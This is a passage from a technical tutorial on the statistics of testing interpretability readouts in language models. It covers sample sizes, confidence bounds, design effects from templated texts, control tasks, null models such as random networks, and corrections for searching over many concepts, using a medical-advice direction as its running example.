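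A bound that holds for every distribution is usually loose. The Wilson interval needs about half as many samples as Hoeffding's bound. It extends at most 10 points either side of its centre with 93 samples, and at most 5 points with 381. But it only works for hits and misses, while Hoeffding's bound also covers graded values, such as the share of raters who agree with the readout on each text.

### Telling a readout from chance

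Often we only want to know whether a readout does better than guessing. Suppose we again draw random pairs of one advice text and one other text, and count a win whenever the advice text gets the higher readout. How many pairs do we need to tell a true win rate of 70 percent from the 50 percent expected by chance?

With 20 pairs, a readout needs at least 15 wins for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. A readout with a true win rate of 70 percent gets that many in only 42 percent of tests, so a non-significant result on 20 pairs is weak evidence that the readout is no better than chance.

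To work out a better number, we put the passing mark 1.96 standard errors above the chance rate $p_0$, so that chance seldom reaches it. For a power of 80 percent, the true rate $p_1$ must then lie another 0.84 standard errors above the mark. This gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

With $p_0=0.5$ and $p_1=0.7$, the formula gives 47 pairs. The formula again uses a normal approximation, and an exact binomial calculation gives 49 pairs, with at least 32 wins needed to pass. A true rate of 60 percent would require about 200 pairs and one of 55 percent about 780, because halving the gap between the true rate and 50 percent roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

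This calculation treats the chance rate as known. To show that the direction fires on 70 percent of advice texts and only 50 percent of other texts, we have to measure both rates, and each measurement has some error. Detecting that difference with 80 percent power takes about 93 texts in each group. Comparing formal with casual advice takes the same number if the rates are also 70 and 50 percent.

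In a very large test, a readout too weak to be useful can still pass a significance test. With 10,000 pairs, a direction that wins 52 percent of the time will score significantly above chance in about 98 percent of tests. The tester should decide beforehand what win rate would be high enough to matter, and report the confidence interval as well as the p-value.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. It also suits a test of use, where we compare a model's answers with and without the medical-advice direction. For a difference $\delta$ and 80 percent power, the number of questions is

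$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the true difference between the two models' scores. The other two terms are the random variation in each model's answers, divided by the number of answers per question.

In Miller's example, which has no random variation in the answers, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. That number uses $\omega^2=1/9$, but Miller's assumptions (scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models) give $1/12$, which lowers it to 727. Either way, a few dozen questions can't show that deleting a direction has no effect, unless the effects of interest are much larger than 3 points.

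### Rare concepts

The hit rate depends only on the positives, so the total number of texts in a sample of ordinary text can be a poor guide to how much we know.

In the rare-concept simulation by Yan and colleagues, the concept occurs in one input in 1,000. The neuron fires on 5 percent of all inputs, and its true hit rate is 90 percent. A sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about 10 positives. If the neuron fires on 9 of them, the Wilson interval for the hit rate runs from 60 to 98 percent. The neuron would fire on about 500 inputs in total, and with 9 positives among them, the interval for precision runs from 1 to 3 percent.

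Accuracy converged fastest in the simulations because every input counts towards it. For this neuron, though, it converges to 95 percent, while a readout that never fired would be 99.9 percent accurate. A score can be precise and still not help decide whether the neuron detects the concept.

For AUROC, Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues (2004), in *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, derived a bound on the error that holds whatever the distribution of the readouts. Using their result, Yan and colleagues give the margin at 95 percent confidence as

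$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n\rho(1-\rho)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of positives. What counts is the product $n\rho(1-\rho)$. For 10,000 texts at a frequency of 1 percent, it is 99. For 400 texts, half of them positive, it is 100, so the two sets give nearly the same guarantee, a margin of about 14 points.

The 10,000 texts contain 990,000 pairs of a positive and a negative, compared with 40,000 in the balanced set. But each of the 100 positives appears in 9,900 pairs, so an unusual readout on one of them affects all 9,900. Adding negatives doesn't reduce this error. Searching for advice texts is usually a much easier way to add positives than labeling more ordinary text at random.

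Like Hoeffding's bound, the AUROC bound is cautious. A common approximation, which assumes a particular shape for the distributions of the readouts, puts the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ at

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right)+(n_0-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_1n_0}}$$

with $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives. For an AUROC of 0.8, it gives a margin of about 5 points for the 10,000 texts and 4 for the balanced 400.

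### Low false-alarm rates

Testing for a rare concept also requires many negatives, because precision depends heavily on the false-alarm rate when a concept is rare. In the first section's example, a hit rate of 80 percent and 10 false alarms in 100 negatives gave a precision of 7 percent for a concept found in 1 percent of texts. The Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 5.5 to 17.4 percent. If we hold the hit rate at 80 percent, precision could be anywhere from 4 to 13 percent.

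To reach a precision of 90 percent with the same hit rate and frequency, the direction would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09 percent. The rule for perfect records applies to false alarms too, so showing this takes about 3,300 negatives with no false alarms. If only one text in 1,000 gives advice, it takes about 34,000. A direction with a true rate of exactly 0.09 percent would usually produce a few false alarms among 3,300 texts, so in practice either its true rate must be lower than the target or the test must be larger.

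Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes more negatives than showing that it is below some limit. With $k$ false alarms, the standard error is roughly the rate divided by $\sqrt k$. Ten false alarms in 10,000 texts suggest a rate of 0.1 percent, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.05 to 0.18 percent. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes 100 false alarms, which at a rate of 0.1 percent requires about 100,000 negatives. A tester doesn't have to read all of these, because only texts on which the direction fires can be false alarms. They can run the direction on a large corpus and read only those texts.

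Hoeffding's bound isn't useful for such low rates. It requires 1.8 million samples to guarantee a margin of 0.1 percentage points, because it doesn't account for the small variance of rare events.

### Numbers for common questions

All the numbers below assume independent samples and 95 percent confidence. Where the table mentions detecting something, the power is 80 percent.

| Question | Samples needed |
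|---|---|
| Does the readout beat a chance rate of 50%, if its true rate is 70%? | 49 |
| The same, if its true rate is 60%? | About 200 |
| Is the hit rate higher than the false-alarm rate, if they are 70% and 50%? | About 93 positives and 93 negatives |
| Is the hit rate above 95%? | 59 positives without a miss |
| Is the hit rate above 99%? | 299 positives without a miss |
| Is the false-alarm rate below 1%? | 299 negatives without a false alarm |
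| Is the false-alarm rate below 0.1%? | 2,995 negatives without a false alarm |
| What is the hit rate, within 10 points? | 93 positives (Wilson) or 185 (Hoeffding) |
| What is the hit rate, within 5 points? | 381 positives (Wilson) or 738 (Hoeffding) |
| What is the AUROC, with a guaranteed margin of 10 points? | 738 if half are positives, 18,631 if 1% are |

These numbers assume that we chose one readout and one concept before testing. If we search over many readouts or concepts, we need to correct for the search. Each group we want to make a claim about also needs enough samples of its own. A test with 93 positives gives a margin of 10 points for the overall hit rate, but if only 20 of the texts are casual, that is too few for a precise estimate of the hit rate on casual advice.

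### Related texts

The assumption of independence often fails. Testers commonly write a few templates, such as "My doctor told me to take ___ for ___", and fill in the blanks to produce hundreds of texts. If the direction misses one text from a template, it is more likely to miss the others.

Suppose each template has $m$ texts, every outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two outcomes from the same template have correlation $\rho$. (This $\rho$ has nothing to do with the share of positives above.) The variance of their sum is $m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, so the variance of their average is

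$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of texts by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If a test uses 200 texts, ten from each of 20 templates, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1+9\times0.5=5.5$. The 200 texts then give about as much information as 36 independent ones. If the direction gets 180 of the 200 right, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 76 to 96 percent, compared with 85 to 93 percent if all 200 texts were independent.

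Filling in the same templates more often barely helps. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of templates divided by $\rho$, so 20 templates never give more information than 40 independent texts. A margin of 10 points requires 93 independent texts. To match that, we would need 52 templates with ten texts each (520 texts) or 70 templates with two texts each (140 texts).

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the design effect on real results. One dataset contained many versions of each of 250 templates for grade-school maths problems. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much a small language model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The correlation within a template was 0.74, so going from five to ten problems per template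 lowers the standard deviation by only about 2 percent.

The correlation depends heavily on what the samples share. For programming tasks from the same software repository, Qiu found a typical value of about 0.04. None of these were concept tests, so we can't use the figures to predict the correlation for medical advice. Rewordings of one leaflet may be closer to the maths templates, and posts from one large forum closer to the repositories.

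Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which we can compute from the observed results without estimating the correlation separately. For each template, we add up the differences between the outcomes and the overall average, then square that sum. We add these squares across templates, take the square root and divide by the number of texts. If the 20 misses among our 200 texts all come from two templates, the standard error is 6.7 points, the same as for 18 hits in 20 independent texts. Treating all 200 texts as independent would give 2.1 points.

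Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | About 1,030 |
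| MGSM (maths questions in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | About 710 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | About 2,900 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but is worth only about a third as much.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. If each of our 20 templates had exactly one miss in ten, the differences within every template would cancel, and the clustered standard error would be zero. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on clustered standard errors were too narrow in small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. With 100 maths problems from ten templates, Qiu found that ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score 51 percent of the time, and that resampling whole templates raised this to 85 percent. Resampling repositories never worked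 when all the programming tasks came from one repository, because every resample contained the same tasks.

Qiu had more success with a correlation estimated from other data. Widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect brought coverage with ten templates up to 93 percent. For medical advice, a pilot could use 15 templates with four texts each. Let $B$ be four times the variance of the template averages and $W$ the average variance within templates. The estimated correlation is then

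$$\hat\rho=\frac{B-W}{B+3W}$$

If $B=0.35$ and $W=0.07$, it is 0.5. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources for such a pilot, because predictions from smaller pilots were much less accurate.

The two texts in a matched pair are also related, but this helps, because whatever they share cancels out when you compare them. A hundred pairs count as 100 samples of the difference, provided the pairs don't come from a handful of templates.

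### Applying the formulas to published studies

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts in two language models. For each concept, another language model wrote texts that contained it. The texts without the concept included ordinary responses and harder cases that used a related word in a different sense. Each concept had 144 training texts and about 72 test texts. The difference of averages did best, with a mean AUROC of 0.942. A linear probe scored 0.940, and ready-made sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.695.

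72 texts are too few to justify reporting a single concept's AUROC to three decimal places. If half of them are positives, the AUROC bound gives a margin of 32 points. The approximate standard error for an AUROC of 0.94 is 3 points, so the interval runs from about 0.88 to nearly 1. A score of 0.94 on one concept can therefore show that a direction is far better than chance, but not that it is better than another direction that scores 0.91.

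The averages over 500 concepts are much more precise. If the errors for different concepts were independent, the standard error from the choice of test texts would be $0.03/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.1 points. But Wu and colleagues used the same ordinary negatives for all the concepts to save money, so some of the errors are probably correlated. If the correlation between any two concepts' errors were 0.1, the design effect would be 51 and the standard error about 0.9 points. The gap between 0.942 and 0.695 would still be far larger than that. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between the difference of averages and the probe.

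Wu and colleagues' balanced test is weak evidence of how the directions would perform on ordinary text. If a direction gave no false alarms on 36 negatives, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8 percent. For a concept found in 1 percent of texts, its precision could then be as low as 11 percent, even with a perfect hit rate. They ran a second test with 3,600 extra negatives, where no false alarms would support a rate below 0.1 percent. The ranking of the methods changed little, although two of the weaker methods did much worse. They set each threshold to maximise the F1 score, and if they did so on the test texts, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

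The same language model wrote all the positive texts, so the directions may respond to how that model writes about a concept. No interval computed from these texts accounts for this possibility, because for this purpose the positives are a single group, like Qiu's tasks from one repository. A classifier that only counted the words in the texts, without using the tested models' activations, had a mean AUROC of 0.914. Wu and colleagues say that this classifier exploits statistical biases in machine-written text.

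Sahoo and colleagues' probe for types of reasoning, which was 100 percent accurate, is a more extreme case. They had 750 problems in total, so a perfect score supports a claim of at most about 99.6 percent accuracy on new problems from the same three benchmarks. The claim about reasoning depends on the number of benchmarks for each type, and each type had only one.

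## Comparing the result with what chance produces

The linear probes in Wu and colleagues' test did far better than guessing, but only slightly better than the classifier that just counted words. To interpret a score, we need to know what score the same procedure would produce if the model didn't have the concept.

### Probes that learn the concept themselves

The early layers of a language model contain little more than the words of the text. A probe that can read those words may learn from its labelled examples that "dose" and "twice a day" go with medical advice, even if the model never combines them into a concept of medical advice. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. More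 training examples therefore make a high score easier to reach whether or not the model has the concept, while more test examples only make the estimate of that score more precise.

Their remedy is a control task, which they developed for part-of-speech tagging. The probe has to give each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. If "dog" draws "preposition", every "dog" in the training and test sentences counts as a preposition. The only way to learn such labels is to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

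$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Here are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

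The large neural network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task, so its small advantage on the real task may come from its own capacity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, didn't reduce the memorising, but using a much smaller network did. Training on a small fraction of the roughly 40,000 sentences also raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy, since a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary tags. On a second task, predicting which word another word depends on, the large network did slightly better on random labels (93.0 percent) than on real ones (92.3 percent).

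Selectivity can also change the conclusion drawn from comparing networks. A linear probe scored 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, a difference small enough to suggest that training added almost nothing. Selectivity differed more, at 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe there must rely on something the trained network computes.

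*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes, but other work criticises them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while in a control task it always has the same tag. Pure memorisation is the best way to solve a control task, so the task is a poor stand-in for one that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that got 74.48 percent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on the control task comes from the probe alone. That doubt seems right, because the activations do contain word identity, and ELMo's layers differ in how easily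 a probe can read it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A long list of memorised tags takes many bits to send, so a probe that memorises them scores worse on this measure even when its accuracy is high.

A control task for medical advice needs something that recurs across texts, as words do across sentences. This could be the medicine a text mentions. We could assign each medicine a random label, such as 1 for every text about ibuprofen and 0 for every text about paracetamol. If the probe learns these labels easily, its score for medical advice may also depend on memorised names.

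### Null models and the claims they test

In a null model, the tester has removed the concept from the labels, the readout or the network. Running the whole test on it, including any choice of layer or threshold, shows what result the procedure gives without the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several null models and notes that they are useful for answering different questions.

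Shuffling the labels among the texts tests whether the readout has any relation to the label. It exposes a probe that has fitted noise, or a layer that looked best by luck. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to formality as well as to medical advice, so it can't show which of the two the readout detects.

Shuffling the labels separately within each style is a stricter test than shuffling them all together. Suppose 80 of 100 formal texts give medical advice and 20 of 100 casual texts do. A probe that uses only style can then get 80 percent right. It would get about 50 percent after a full shuffle, but still 80 percent after a shuffle within styles, because 80 of the formal texts and 20 of the casual ones would still be labeled as medical advice. If our probe scores 85 percent, we should compare that with 80 percent rather than 50.

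*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of shuffle. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will make the model succeed at a task. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes trained on the true labels scored higher than these controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

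Comparing a direction with random ones tests whether it is special. This suits ready-made readouts such as neurons, which did no better than random directions in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of top-ten lists. A direction fitted to labels beats random directions too easily. In the earlier simple model, with 100 independent directions and a strong concept, the AUROC of a random direction typically differs from 0.5 by only about 0.07, while a direction fitted to just ten texts per group gets 80 percent of new texts right. Directions fitted to shuffled labels are a fairer comparison because they can overfit just as easily.

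Randomly rotating the whole activation space keeps all the information but mixes every neuron with the others. This can show whether individual neurons matter, but it is useless as a null model for a linear probe with the regularisation described earlier, because the probe finds the rotated direction and scores the same.

Randomising the network's weights tests whether training produced what the probe detects. If all the weights are randomised, the comparison shows what training as a whole contributes, but if the word embeddings (the vectors through which words enter the network) keep their trained values, it shows only what the later layers add to them.

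Testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training, shows when the readout appears. A probe for medical advice that does as well after 1 percent of training as at the end can't depend on anything the model learned later. Checkpoints aren't random draws, so they give a curve over training time, not a p-value.

### How many null runs are enough

Suppose we shuffle the labels $B$ times and compute a score each time. The p-value is

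$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of null scores at least as high as the real one}}{1+B}$$

The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real score. If the null hypothesis is true, the real labels are like one more shuffle, so the real score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ scores. It comes first with probability $1/(B+1)$, which is the smallest possible p-value.

With 19 null runs, the p-value can't go below 1/20, or 0.05, and with 999 it can't go below 0.001. This limit doesn't depend on the number of texts, so it is the same for 19 null runs on two million texts as for 19 on 200. If one of the 19 null probes matches the real one, the p-value rises to 0.10.

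More texts reduce the random variation in each score. Suppose the direction classifies 55 percent of texts correctly. In a balanced test of 200 texts, about one shuffle in ten would do as well, so even 999 null runs would give a p-value of about 0.1. With 2,000 texts, almost no shuffle would reach 55 percent, and the p-value would fall to 0.001, the lowest value 999 runs can give. A search over many concepts needs smaller p-values, and therefore more null runs.

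Shuffling labels takes little compute because the tester can reuse the stored activations. A randomised network has to process every text again, which tempts people to use only one. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with a single untrained network, and with one null run this formula can't give a p-value below 0.5. The formula also works for TCAV scores, with sets of fake positives as the null runs. This is safer than TCAV's own t-test, which a meaningless concept can pass.

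### Explanations found in random networks

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A type of analysis common at the time found places in its brain whose signal seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. A scan of this type divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes. If each is tested separately at a threshold of 0.001, noise alone will produce about 130 positive results. After a correction for this problem, no active regions remained, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*.

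*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. It collects reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. Its own demonstration uses 300 sentences from film reviews, run through a randomly initialised BERT. Some summaries of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05. Correcting for the number of tests would remove those correlations. Cases where a probe of a random network really does beat guessing are harder to deal with.

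To measure how much of a probe's score a random network can match, the paper compared trained models with 100 randomised versions of each. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. A random network still passes on the words of a review in scrambled form, and words like "wonderful" are probably enough for a linear probe. BERT's training may still help, because the advantage over random networks grew towards the later layers, and the test could have missed a small improvement. With 1,000 sentences, an accuracy has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

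A third experiment used the small language model Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time, the random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings. A probe could explain about 45 percent of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38 percent after all the random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the end they were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. Comparing the trained layers only with guessing would have credited them with a lot of geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

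*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check on sparse autoencoders, using trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers scored automated descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder by how well each description predicted where its feature was active. In many settings, the randomised models scored about as well as the trained ones, and the gap was narrower for the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

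They also found that features of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific words, which made the features easy to describe. In the trained models, features became less tied to single words in later layers. A feature that fires on "ibuprofen" could get an excellent score in either network, so the score alone is no evidence that the model has a concept of medical advice.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers a comparison with random networks a low bar, and proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first decides which questions about the model an explanation should answer, which explanations to allow and how to measure errors. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest average error

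$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[D\big(q(\text{model}),S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $q$ is a question, $q(\text{model})$ is the true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives, and $D$ measures how far apart the two are. For a probe, the questions might be the labels of texts, the allowed explanations might be all linear directions, and $D$ might count misclassified texts. The direction fitted to our samples is then an estimate of the best direction and needs a measure of uncertainty, like any other estimate.

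More samples make the estimate more precise, but several explanations may still tie for the lowest error. The paper calls such a task non-identifiable, as when two concepts are completely confounded. Separating the explanations then requires a new kind of question, such as what the model does after someone changes its activations.

### Testing whether the model uses the concept

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a readout can pass its null controls and still leave open what the model does with it. It reports training sparse autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. A feature's "concept" was the next word (or piece of a word) most overrepresented where the feature was active. The feature passed if that word came next more than four times as often there as in the text overall.

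The null controls in each of the four settings were a random direction, a real feature with its coordinates scrambled, a noisy copy of a real feature, and a feature that was almost never active. All 16 controls failed the test. None scored above 1.2, while the real features behind the scrambled and noisy versions scored 137 to 187. The paper calls this a limited set of controls, because even the noisy copies kept hardly any of the original association. Sixteen rejections are also too few to rule out, by the rule for perfect records, that the test accepts up to 17 percent of such nulls.

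The researchers then took the 150 features with the strongest associations in each setting and subtracted each feature's contribution from the activations. On text they hadn't used to choose the concepts, they measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next word. If $\Delta_C$ is the average increase in prediction loss where the next word was the concept, and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the increase elsewhere, the test statistic is

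$$S=\frac{\Delta_C-\Delta_{\text{other}}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

A feature counted as supported if $S$ was above 1.96 and the loss on the concept itself increased. Of the 405 features that could be evaluated, 45 percent passed. Control features that were about as active but had a different concept passed 0.5 percent of the time, based on a majority vote among three controls per feature. With a single control, the rate was about 2 percent, close to what the threshold would produce by chance. So a strong association makes a specific effect much more likely, but more than half of the features that passed the first test didn't pass the second.

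This can happen because the places where a feature is active differ from other places in many ways. The model may compute the feature alongside whatever it uses to predict the word, so the two rise and fall together on every text, however many the researcher adds. Subtracting the feature leaves the text and the rest of that layer's activations unchanged, so any change in the prediction must come from the subtraction.

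The failures are harder to interpret, since the intervention may have missed a real effect. As a check, the researchers used the model's gradients to find directions that should affect the prediction of the concept word, then removed them. In the two Pythia-160M settings, the test detected 90 percent of these. In one Pythia-410M setting, removing the direction had the wrong relative effect 93 percent of the time, so we can conclude little from a feature's failure there. In the two settings where the check worked, 40 percent of the features passed.

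Redundancy can also hide a real effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Deleting A (setting it to 0) never changes the output, because B still copies the input. Repeating the deletion on a million inputs would give the same null result. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that A can affect the output.

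*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also tried this, by activating features where they were normally silent. Of the 405 features, 65 percent passed this activation test, including 100 that had failed the deletion test, and 30 percent passed neither. The activation test had no matched controls, so we don't know how often an unrelated feature would pass it. Activating a feature can also create an effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so passing this test is weaker evidence that the model uses the feature than passing the deletion test.

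The 45 percent is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 29 to 58 percent. That is about as wide as 45 independent features would give, because many features shared a concept or came from the same setting. The researchers also changed the procedure after seeing an earlier result (46 percent, against 7 percent for controls). Of the original 600 features, 191 had a concept too rare in the test text to evaluate. For 118 of these, the concept was the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in the text used to choose concepts, all in one article, and never in the test text. Counting all 191 as failures would lower the result to 31 percent.

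Repeating an intervention over many texts shows whether its effect is consistent and specific to the concept. Suppose deleting the medical-advice direction lowers the probability that the model recommends a doctor by 10 points on advice texts and by 2 points on other texts, with a standard deviation of 30 points across texts in each group. With 100 texts in each group, the difference of 8 points has a standard error of 4.2, so $S$ is 1.9, just below the threshold. With 400 in each group, $S$ is 3.8. Deleting some other direction might have the same effect, so we still need null runs. If we delete 999 random directions, scaled to change the activations by the same amount, and none produces as large a difference between the two groups, the p-value is 0.001.

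## Searching over many concepts or neurons

The p-value of 0.001 from 999 random directions is valid only if we chose the medical-advice direction before seeing any results. If we had tried 1,000 directions and kept the one with the largest effect, we would expect one of them to reach that p-value by luck. Researchers often search this way, scoring one neuron against a long list of concepts, or one concept against every feature of a sparse autoencoder, and reporting the best match.

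### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose we use 200 texts to score a neuron against 1,000 concepts, and the neuron is unrelated to every concept. Its true accuracy for each concept is 50 percent, and each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest of 1,000 independent normal values is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best concept will have a measured accuracy of about 61 percent.

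The highest score also overstates accuracy when some concepts do fit. Suppose the true accuracies vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points. The concept with the highest score will then have a measured accuracy of about 65 percent and a true accuracy of about 56 percent, because it is usually both better than average and helped by chance. With 2,000 texts, its measured accuracy would be about 60 percent and its true accuracy about 59 percent.

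Rare concepts have the noisiest scores, so a search over many concepts picks them too often. If only one text has a label, an unrelated neuron is equally likely to rank that text anywhere, so the AUROC can be anything from 0 to 1. Among 100 such labels, the highest AUROC will be about 0.99.

### How many samples a search needs

The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is called the union bound, and it holds even if the things are related. By Hoeffding's bound, one measured accuracy is off by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. With $M$ candidates, the probability that any of them is off by that much is therefore at most $2Me^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

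$$n=\frac{\ln(40M)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 5 points, the numbers are as follows.

| Search | Candidates | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| One concept, one readout | 1 | 738 |
| A list of 1,000 concepts | 1,000 | 2,120 |
| One concept against every feature of a sparse autoencoder | 24,576 | 2,760 |
| 1,000 concepts against each of those features | 24.6 million | 4,142 |
| Every ten-word description from a vocabulary of 20,000 words | $10^{43}$ | 20,545 |

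The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of $M$, so ten times as many candidates require only about 460 more samples. This makes very large searches practical, as long as the samples are independent and a margin of 5 points in accuracy is good enough. That margin is too wide for a concept found in 1 percent of texts, since a readout that never fires is already 99 percent accurate. Guaranteeing a margin of 10 points in AUROC at that frequency takes 18,631 texts for one concept and about 53,500 texts for 1,000 concepts.

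### A guarantee for the best match

Yan and colleagues, who published their paper in December 2025, apply this argument to any score that matches a neuron with a concept. Let $s(c)$ be the true score of concept $c$ and $\hat s(c)$ the measured one. Let $r(\delta)$ be a margin that the error for a single concept reaches with probability at most $\delta$. Their theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every concept in a list $C$ satisfies

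$$|\hat s(c)-s(c)|\le r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

where $|C|$ is the length of the list. A corollary compares the winner $\hat c$ with the concept $c^*$ that truly fits best:

$$s(\hat c)\ge s(c^*)-2r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

The factor of 2 is needed because the winner's measured accuracy can be too high by up to one margin while the best concept's is too low by up to another. A search over 1,000 concepts with 2,120 texts therefore guarantees only that the winner's true accuracy is within 10 points of the best concept's. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points takes 8,478 texts.

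On their project page, Yan and colleagues list three conditions for the theorem: a finite list of concepts, independent samples from the population of interest, and a score between 0 and 1. The theorem compares the winning concept only with others on the list, which, as Räz warned, may not include the right one.

Two simulations tested the theory. The first drew 1,000 datasets for a single concept and recorded the error that 95 percent of them did not exceed. For a concept present in 5 percent of inputs, with a hit rate and precision of 60 percent, accuracy had the smallest error and AUROC the second smallest. The hit rate, precision and overlap, which use only 5 to 7 percent of the inputs, had larger errors. For the rare concept described earlier, AUROC had a much larger error than precision and overlap.

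In the second simulation, Yan and colleagues searched 1,000 concepts, with frequencies from one in 10,000 to one in 10, for the best match to a neuron that fired on 5 percent of inputs. They picked the concept with the best measured score and calculated how far its true score fell short of the best true score among them. This shortfall shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, as the theory predicts.

Accuracy again had the smallest errors, partly because its range is narrower. Since the neuron fires on 5 percent of inputs and no concept is present in more than 10 percent, accuracy can only be between 85 and 100 percent, while overlap can be from 0 to 100 percent. Losing 2 points of accuracy can therefore mean choosing a much worse concept than losing 2 points of overlap.

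They also labelled neurons in ResNet-50 using 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Depending on the number of images, neuron 2 was labelled "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", and neuron 20 was labelled "python", "reptiles" or "sculpture". They conclude that more images give more accurate labels. This is plausible, since 100 images can cover at most a tenth of ImageNet's categories. But they judged only a few examples, by eye, and "slogan" and "signage" may describe nearly the same pictures.

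### Repeating the search on resampled data

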